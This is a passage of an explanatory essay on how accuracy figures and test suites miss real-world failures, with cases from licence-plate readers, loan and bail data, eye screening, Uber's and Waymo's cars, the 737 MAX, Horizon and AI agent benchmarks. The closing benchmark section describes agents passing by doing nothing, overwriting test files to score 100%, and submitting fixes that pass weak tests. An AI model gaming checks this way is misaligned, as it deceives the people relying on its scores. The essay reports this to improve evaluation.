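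None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because Roseville's officers have to confirm the plate by eye and check that the vehicle is still wanted. The second check is for correctly read plates on vehicles that are no longer wanted, which a measure of reading accuracy would count as successes. In Los Angeles, a police audit found that officers had improperly "investigated" 161 people in two months after plate-reader flags, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Red Banyan says the cameras had read those plates correctly but the hotlists were out of date. Roseville's figures don't show how many of its 416 correct matches were for vehicles that police no longer wanted.

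Flock publishes a much lower error rate. The company says on its website that only nine of every million vehicle alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate, a claim that Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify. At that rate, Flock would have to send about 112 million alerts to produce the 1,011 errors that Roseville found in 1,427 alerts. Roseville may well be an extreme case, but Flock's figure includes only the errors that somebody flags, and a busy dispatcher who dismisses a bad match may not flag it.

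### Outcomes that never happen

A Roseville officer can check an alert by looking at the car. Some decisions leave nothing to check because they prevent the outcome. A bank has to lend to people to find out whether they repay, and a court has to release defendants to find out whether they return for trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this *The Selective Labels Problem*. They were mainly concerned with cases where the person deciding knows something that isn't in the record.

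Suppose 200 people with low incomes apply for loans. The bank's loan officers ask each for a letter from an employer and lend to the 80 who bring one, but they don't record the letters in the database. Four of the 80 default, or 5%. Of the other 120, 36 would have defaulted, so lending to all 200 would have led to 40 defaults, or 20%. A supplier that trains a model on the bank's past loans has outcomes only for the 80. The model predicts a 5% default rate for low-income applicants, and a test on other past loans confirms it. If the bank then lends to all such applicants without asking for letters, it gets four times as many defaults as the model predicted.

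The bank will at least notice when it lends to people who don't repay. It won't notice the opposite mistake, turning down people who would have repaid, because there is no repayment record for a loan it never made. In the example, the loan officers made that mistake with 84 of the 120 people they refused. A model that copied their refusals would look equally good on past loans and keep making the same mistake.

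Several corrections exist, and each needs an assumption that the bank's own loan records can't confirm.

| Correction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Estimate the missing outcomes from accepted cases with similar records | The record contains everything relevant that the decision-maker knew |
| Give extra weight to accepted cases of a kind that usually gets refused | The same, and every kind of case has some chance of acceptance |
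| Compare strict and lenient decision-makers | Cases reach them more or less at random |
| Accept a small random share of the cases that would otherwise be refused | The organisation can lawfully and safely bear the cost of the bad ones |

The first two fail in the loan example because of the letter. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a version of the third, which they call contraction. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and 18 of them miss their court date. A stricter judge releases 80 out of 100, and 14 miss theirs. An evaluator has the algorithm select ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The court knows what all 90 did, so the evaluator can count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. If seven of the ten did, the remaining 80 include 11 who missed court, three fewer than among the stricter judge's 80.

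Contraction can only test an algorithm that is at least as strict as the most lenient judge. The court still does not know how the ten people whom that judge jailed would have behaved. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime, defined to include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The simulation lets the algorithm release some people whom judges had jailed, so it has to estimate their outcomes from similar defendants, as in the first row of the table. The researchers used differences between judges to check how much unrecorded information might change the result.

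### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Cases can also drop out of the count when a system gives no answer. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019) left out 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the model, the local grader or both rated them "ungradable", meaning too poor to assess. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's results.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to such images when patients are waiting. Google's researchers regularly visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A separate study measured the model's accuracy alongside this work.

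Before the system arrived, nurses typically emailed batches of normal-looking photographs to a specialist and got the results one to two weeks later. The model was meant to give results on the spot. It did so for the photographs it accepted, but it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs. Its designers had set a quality threshold to keep it accurate, and the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Uploading each image over slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that the clinic had got through only ten patients in two hours.

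Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist somewhere else on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't leave work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

The model's accuracy on accepted images could not have revealed any of this. In an invented clinic with 1,000 patients and one photograph each, 100 patients have the disease, and the model rejects 21% of photographs whether or not the patient is ill. With 97% sensitivity, the model misses two or three of the 79 ill patients whose photographs it accepts. The other 21 ill patients have to travel, and if a third of them never go, seven cases remain undiagnosed. Another 189 healthy patients have to travel unnecessarily. If the room gets darker and the rejection rate doubles, the sensitivity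 on accepted images may stay at 97%, or rise because only the clearest pictures are left.

The nurses may have been wrong about some of the rejected images. In the 2019 study, when the model and the local grader disagreed about whether an image was gradable, specialists agreed with the model 71% of the time. Guessing from a blurred photograph could be worse for a patient than having to travel to an appointment. The researchers changed the step after the rejection by having specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of automatically sending everyone for an appointment.

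*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a trial, run from December 2018 to March 2020, in which the model detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. Specialists reviewed every image, not only those the model flagged. The paper also reports that 31.5% of the 7,651 patients were referred. That figure combines disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so a health ministry that tracked only referrals couldn't tell an increase in illness from an increase in bad photographs.

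### Calls that end without a person

Companies that use chatbots or voice bots for customer service often report the share of calls that no employee had to take. They call this "containment" or "deflection", and some dashboards label the calls "resolved".

Suppose 1,000 customers each call a bank with one problem. The bot solves 600 of the problems and transfers 100 callers to staff. The other 300 customers hang up with their problems unsolved. The bank counts every call that doesn't reach staff as resolved, so it reports a 90% resolution rate, although the bot solved only 60% of the problems. If 200 of the customers who hung up call back, get the bot and hang up again, the reported rate rises to 92% (1,100 of 1,200 calls) because their second calls also count as resolved.

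If the bank linked calls from the same customer, it would find the 200 who rang back. The other 100 may have given up, visited a branch or moved their money elsewhere, but the call log doesn't record which. The measure helps a manager planning next week's shifts, who needs to know how many calls will reach staff, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether customers still need those staff.

In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Finance Sector Union disputed a closely related number. The bank announced in July it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying its assessment of the roles had not adequately considered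 all the relevant business considerations.

The bank thereby conceded that it still needed the jobs, but not that the bot had failed. Both sides' claims could be true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week off the staff while customers made 3,000 more, the staff would have 1,000 more calls than before. The dispute suggests that a saving measured only at the bot was a poor guide to the whole call centre's workload. It isn't evidence that the bank counted frustrated customers as satisfied ones, because it didn't establish how the bot's calls ended.

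### Cases that staff keep away from the tool

Employees who work with a tool every day learn where it goes wrong, and many quietly stop giving it those cases. Suppose an insurer's tool processes 1,000 claims a month. It gets 2% of the 800 routine claims wrong and 30% of the 200 awkward ones, for a total of 76 errors, or 7.6%. After a few months, staff can recognise most of the awkward claims and handle 150 of them by hand. The software hasn't changed, but the tool now makes 31 errors in 850 claims, or 3.6%.

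These workarounds are often sensible, and they are typical of what Hollnagel calls work-as-done. The customers with awkward claims probably get better decisions. But the supplier no longer receives the cases it needs to improve the tool, and the insurer's managers may take the lower error rate as a reason to cut the staff whose workarounds produced it. The awkward claims would then go back to the tool.

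Milder workarounds affect the figures too. When a Thai nurse edited a photograph until the system accepted it, the rejection rate fell slightly, although the clinic's lighting was as bad as before. In Roseville, a dispatch supervisor wrote that it was easier now that staff had memorised the repeatedly misread plate. Forrester criticises this as working around an error instead of reporting it. That seems unfair to the department as a whole, since Red Banyan says that in April 2025 another supervisor told Flock that 16 of the previous week's 17 flagged plates were wrong. But memorising the plate makes each new false alert easier to ignore, and a newly hired dispatcher won't know the plate.

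The insurer could detect its own workaround by comparing the 1,000 claims that customers sent in with the 850 that went through the tool, but the supplier usually has only the 850 figure.

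## Untested assumptions about users and surroundings

The insurer's supplier assumed that staff would send every claim through the tool. Because this assumption was about people, the supplier could have tested the software for years without learning that the assumption was false. Assumptions about the surroundings, such as what "received" means in a warehouse, are just as hard to check by testing only the software.

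### How a machine can pass its tests and still fail

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how such assumptions fit into the case for building a system. They separate the machine from its environment. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary based on their work, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Customers want something to be true of the environment, and the machine is only a means to that. Zave writes that when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing" that matters.

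Their argument has three parts, shown here for an invented level crossing and for the invoice tool. The letters are the usual ones, so *R* now stands for the requirement, not the record.

| | Meaning | Level crossing | Invoice tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement *R* | What people want to be true of the world | No train meets a car on the crossing | The firm pays only for goods that arrived |
| Specification *S* | What the machine does with the signals it gets | The barriers are fully down 30 seconds after a sensor detects a train | The tool pays when the three documents agree |
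| Assumptions *K* | What is true of the world whatever the machine does | Trains take at least 36 seconds from the sensor to the crossing, and drivers stop at the barriers | "Received" means that the whole order has arrived |

The design is sound if *S* and *K* together guarantee *R*, which Jackson and Zave write as

*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

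The sensor is 1,000 metres from the crossing, so trains travelling at up to 100 km/h take at least 36 seconds to get there. If the railway then introduces 160 km/h trains, which take 22.5 seconds, the barriers will finish closing 7.5 seconds after a fast train arrives. But an engineer who triggers the sensor and times the barriers with a stopwatch will still get 30 seconds, so the machine will pass its test. It would also pass on the supplier's own test track if only slow trains run there. The machine's log records the times of each detection and closure, which will still be 30 seconds apart.

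The requirement may be met by luck for a long time. On a quiet road, hundreds of fast trains may pass before one meets a car, and until then the number of collisions stays at zero.

If *S* and *K* guarantee *R*, then *R* can fail only when *S* or *K* does. This gives an upper limit on how often the requirement fails:

P(*R* fails) ≤ P(*S* fails) + P(*K* fails).

Suppose the barriers close late for one train in 100,000, and one train in 50 is fast. The limit is 0.001% + 2%, or 2.001%. If the supplier makes the machine ten times more reliable, the limit falls to 2.0001%. Tests of the machine measure only the first term, but almost all of the risk here comes from the second.

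Nobody can tell from the formula which assumption is false, and nobody can write down every assumption. The crossing, for example, also relies on the sensor still being attached to the track. Finding the assumptions that matter takes knowledge of the place where the machine will work. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research review, describes checking requirements as highly dependent on such knowledge. The supplier often has only an idea of how work is done there, which Hollnagel calls work-as-imagined.

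### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also describes how the software predicted where objects would go.

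The software gave each object it detected a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and, for most labels, a goal. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave no goal to objects labelled "other", which it treated as standing still, or to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross if it had tracked their movement and labelled them a pedestrian throughout. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

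The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between nowhere and along the left lane |
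| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the braking limit, which was longer than it had left.

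Uber had also worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It didn't alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't prevent. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

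Uber's self-driving software was built on the assumption that pedestrians keep to crossings, because its designers hadn't included crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals. Yet nobody at Uber seems to have believed this. The people who trained its operators knew that pedestrians also cross elsewhere, and used a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the car was driving itself.

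The car's emergency check relied on the same assumption. It checked for objects whose predicted path crossed the car's, and the predictions came from the same labels and goals, so it detected no danger until the woman was already in the lane. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The Volvo also had its own independent automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

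Uber's list of past incidents gave no warning. It contained 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months. None was a collision with a pedestrian, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. By then, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The raw data was probably more informative, since the software stored its labels and anyone could have searched for people whose label kept changing. If so, the blindness was incidental in Bajaj's sense, although it was discovered only after a death.

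The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the missing goal, as the probable cause. It attributes that failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. According to records, her account was streaming a television show the whole time. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it, whereas an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blames Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

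Uber also assumed that the operator would stay attentive. It relied on her attention as the main protection in emergencies, and in autumn 2017 it went from two people per car to one. The company could have checked this assumption at any time, because a camera filmed the operator. But managers looked at recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

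Uber later changed the software so that it allows for pedestrians crossing mid-block and keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### Pilots in a simulator and pilots in the air

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor reported too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

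A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why the company didn't rate this as more dangerous. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately act to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. If all this is true, an unwanted activation is a nuisance that a trained crew can deal with.

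Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX. They were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose flight-test guide also assumes that "the pilot will take immediate action".

The company did test pilots' responses in a simulator, making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it without simulating whatever might have caused the movement. This let one test cover every possible cause, but it left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. Besides setting off MCAS, a faulty sensor affects the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit and triggers the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall.

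| What the pilots faced | Boeing's simulator tests | The two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nose moving down, trim wheel turning, heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| Alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

The simulator pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose, while the accident crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered most. The tests checked the assumption about pilots only in conditions where it was likely to be true.

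Later checks depended on this result. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the safety requirements were for the systems that supported MCAS. The FAA approved the assessment. When Boeing extended MCAS in March 2016, two years and seven months before the first crash, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator and the rating stayed the same.

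The same aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before the Lion Air crash, which gave a chance to find the problem. On that flight, a different crew countered several nose-down movements, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and cut the power to the stabiliser motor. The captain then switched the power back on, the problem returned, and he cut it again. The crew finished the flight by trimming manually. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in roughly this way, but faster. According to the NTSB's summary, the captain told an engineer after landing about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel alerts. The summary doesn't list the automatic nose-down movements among the problems he reported.

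On the next flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered nearly every movement with the trim switches but never cut the power. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a fuller description of the procedure in the flight manual. This was meant to make the assumption true, but safety still depended on it. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The power seems to have been back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

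Robert Sumwalt, the chairman of the NTSB, spoke of a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and "the real-world experiences of these crews". He also pointed out that the recommendations don't include an analysis of the pilots' actions.

The assumption about pilots became deadly only in combination with other failures. A sensor had to fail first, and MCAS could act on one sensor's reading even when the other's differed. The NTSB mentions training and pilots' earlier experience among the factors that affect a crew's response. The House Transportation Committee's report on the aircraft also covers competitive pressure on Boeing, the FAA's delegation of its oversight and conflicts of interest. The weakness in the method was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found that nobody had a way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular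 design, and that the existing methods weren't "very satisfactory".

### Software faults recorded as branch debts

Horizon was the accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office. It calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt owed by the sub-postmaster who ran it.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the Post Office's debt-collection process was also a machine, and Horizon was part of its environment. The requirement was to recover money that branches had actually lost. The procedure of claiming each shortfall from the sub-postmaster met that requirement only if Horizon's figures were right.

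Suppose a fault records a customer's £500 deposit twice. Horizon now expects £500 more than the branch has. If the sub-postmaster pays in £500 to make the accounts balance, the database will contain a shortfall followed by a repayment. It would contain the same two entries if the sub-postmaster had taken £500 from the till and put it back. Anyone who counts the causes of shortfalls from these records will attribute all of them to branches, however many the software caused.

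The repayment also makes the system look more reliable, because a person who pays seems to accept the figure. A conviction makes it look more reliable still. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the branch accounts, such as the customer's receipt or the bank's record of the deposit.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, attributes the harm to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon" (*Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*). Some people were liable for small sums, while others went to prison (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025) puts the number of wrongful convictions at around 1,000 and reports that at least 13 suicides may be connected to the scandal.

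The sub-postmasters exposed the faults by complaining for years and eventually suing. In December 2019, about 20 years after Horizon began operating, the High Court in London ruled that bugs in the system could cause shortfalls. The inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025, more than two decades after the first complaints.

An honest mistake about the software can't explain a delay that long. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports the inquiry's finding that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes Williams as saying that several senior people who knew of the bugs "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Nigel Railton, the chair of the Post Office,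 says many people made harmful choices over two decades and the organisation didn't listen to postmasters. The accounting rule hid the faults from anyone who saw only the figures, but better records alone would not have stopped people who knew about the faults and kept prosecuting.

### What carries over to AI

MCAS followed a fixed rule about a sensor reading, and Horizon was accounting software. Only the Uber car relied on machine learning, and even there the missing goal for jaywalkers looks like a gap in a designed rule. So none of the three cases shows that learned models are especially prone to false assumptions.

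The logic applies to AI because *S*, *K* ⊢ *R* doesn't depend on how the machine works inside. A neural network that reads invoices perfectly will still overpay if an order marked "received" can be incomplete.

The two cases differ in how easily someone can find the assumptions. Boeing could give investigators a list of those it had used. The invoice tool's assumption about "received" came from its training data, so an investigator who asked the supplier for a similar list might find nothing about warehouses on it.

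Learning from data can also remove an assumption. A model trained to predict people's movements from enough street recordings will learn that many of them cross mid-block, even if no engineer thought of it. The recordings must include such people and label them correctly. If the Post Office had trained a fraud detector on the convictions it had won, the model would have learned to flag the branches where the software went wrong.

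The assumption about human attention carries over most directly, since many AI products rely on a person to catch their mistakes. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when automation rarely fails. Suppose an AI tool gets 500 of every 10,000 cases wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so 50 get through. The supplier improves the tool until it makes only ten errors and, assuming the same catch rate, expects one to get through. But the reviewer has become used to approving everything and now catches only 20%, so eight get through. In this example the better tool is still much safer, but it lets through eight times as many errors as the supplier predicted. A supplier that measured the reviewer's catch rate only with the old tool would not detect the drop.

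These cases also can't show how often false assumptions lead to harm, because they are famous for ending in disaster. Most systems probably run for years on slightly wrong assumptions without hurting anyone. Hazard analysis, which looks for dangerous combinations before they occur, also has to deal with the many wrong assumptions that may never cause harm.

### Waymo's cars in a closed work zone

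On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running its fully driverless service on any freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. No injuries have been reported so far.

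The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones after corrective measures. Its order covers testing as well as passenger service, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), though Paoletto writes that Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states. It had opened them to the public only a year earlier. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt in California in 2026.

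Waymo says that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. A measure of injury crashes would therefore not include them. If the cars' crash-free miles inside the closure count towards the total, they slightly lower the injury-crash rate.

That rate is very good. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The distance was 271 million miles, and the gap was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). These figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

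An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Both comparisons depend on how researchers match the cars with human drivers. Loupia advises caution about Waymo's method, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, argues that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. But it would take a large error to hide a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers.

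But such an average can hide a serious hazard if the hazard is rare. Suppose Waymo's cars enter 100 more closures, each with a 1% chance of injuring someone. The expected number of injury crashes rises from 185 to 186, and the reduction relative to human drivers falls from 82.0% to 81.9%. That change would be too small to notice in the company's figures, although road workers might reasonably object to the risk.

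The crash figures are good evidence that the cars have hurt fewer people than human drivers would have on the same roads. They can't show whether the cars are safe around road workers, because closures make up very little of the distance driven. The incursions are direct evidence of a recurring failure at closures, but they don't show how Waymo compares with human drivers, who also end up in closed lanes, because Paoletto gives no rate for either. The article also gives no technical cause, so blaming a specific assumption, such as one about how crews mark a closure, would be a guess.

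The DMV could act before anyone was hurt because it counted the incursions themselves. To get its freeway service back, Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Driving more miles on open freeways would not prove that.

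## How test suites inherit their designers' picture of the task

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by operating software. Most of the test scores that buyers see for them come from a test suite, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt (the success check). These scores have the same limit as Waymo's freeway miles. Designers have to picture the work before they can test a system on it, so a failure they didn't picture will rarely lower a score.

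### Building a suite in four steps

Several research groups have closely examined τ-bench, a test suite in which an AI agent serves customers of an imaginary airline or online shop. A language model plays each customer. A task consists of the customer's instructions, a database of bookings or orders, and the company's rules. The agent chats with the customer and can look up and change entries in the database. When the chat ends, the success check compares the database with the one final state that the designers consider correct, and searches the agent's replies for any facts the customer needed.

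The designers first choose the tasks. τ-bench has 115 for the shop and 50 for the airline, all in English. Because τ-bench checks for a correct final state, a customer who only wants advice about whether to travel would make a poor task. SWE-bench, a widely used family of programming suites, takes its tasks from problem reports in 12 popular Python projects and checks success by running tests that the projects' developers wrote when they fixed each problem (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *UTBoost*). A problem that nobody fixed, or that somebody fixed without writing a test, can't become a task.

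The designers then build the environment in which the agent works. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found some faults here that lowered scores and others that raised them. OSWorld, a suite of everyday computer tasks, relies on live websites, and 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because the sites had changed. This lowered one agent's score in that part of the suite by 28 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, another programming suite, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a suite comes out, which keeps scores comparable. However, a frozen suite can't measure how well an agent handles changes to a real website.

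The next step is writing the success check, and τ-bench shows how it can go wrong. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes all these tasks. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A real customer would notice the silence at once, but the check can't detect it because a polite refusal and no reply produce the same final database.

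Finally, averaging the results can hide flaws in a suite. An agent that does nothing would score only about 16% over all 165 τ-bench tasks, and few readers of a league table would ask how it passed any of them. An average also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of address changes and refunds, and an agent succeeds at 95% of the address changes and 45% of the refunds. It scores 70%, but a shop where nine in ten requests are for refunds and the rest are for address changes can expect a success rate of 50%.

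Averages can hide differences between customers too. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people from four countries played the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants from the United States, but the rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of these participants spoke African American Vernacular English.

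Zhu and colleagues turned faults like these into a checklist. Under it, an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the suite is supposed to test, and the success check should pass only attempts that complete the task. Of the ten popular suites they assessed, seven had flaws in the tasks or environment, seven had flaws in the success check, and none met all the criteria for reporting results.

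The checklist is useful, but it measures a suite only against what its designers intended. A suite of invoices from the supplier's earlier customers could satisfy every item and still contain no case like the manufacturing firm's missing pallets.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient

Programming should be some of the easier work to grade automatically, since a computer can run the result. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the SWE-bench suites, has 731 public tasks, and leading models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had encouraged other developers to use the suite, but in 2026 it audited the suite and withdrew that recommendation, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

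An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers separately reviewed each of these tasks. The researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the suite) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the suite is broken.

Faults in a test can raise or lower a score. An overly strict test rejects correct work, for example because it requires a function name that the instructions never mention. A low-coverage test checks too little, so incomplete work passes. Low coverage is the greater risk to a buyer, because the failures it misses will turn up later in the buyer's own software. In other tasks, the fault is in the instructions, which leave out a requirement or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

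Yu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make seaborn's curve-fitting function handle missing data in two columns, *x* and *y*. The developers' test uses data with gaps in both columns. One AI-written fix deletes the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then have different lengths. It passes the test because both columns lose the same number of values, but it fails if only *x* has a gap. The result would be worse if *x* lacked a value in one row and *y* in another, because the lengths would match and the function would fit a curve through wrongly paired numbers without any error message.

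Yu and colleagues used a language model to write additional tests and repaired the program that reads the test results. In two versions of SWE-bench, they found 345 faulty fixes that the original system had marked as passing. The corrections affected 24.4% of the leaderboard entries in one version and 40.9% in the other.

Low coverage is probably more common than audits suggest. In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, it was the problem engineers named most often, while the AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1%. The filter that chose tasks for both reviews relied on models' attempts and traces of their failures, so it may have missed tasks with lenient tests, which produce few failures.

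The audit's figures also imply that models passed many broken tasks. If 34.1% of tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so at least 14.4% of all tasks must have been both broken and passed. Low coverage was the main fault in only 9.4%, so models must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or faulty instructions. They may have guessed the missing requirement or seen the original fix in their training data, as OpenAI had found with an earlier version of SWE-bench. The engineers may also have judged some sound tasks to be broken.

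### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Even a sound task with thorough tests may not measure what the people running a project want. In an open-source project, maintainers decide which changes to accept ("merge") and then have to work with the resulting code. In a study from March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

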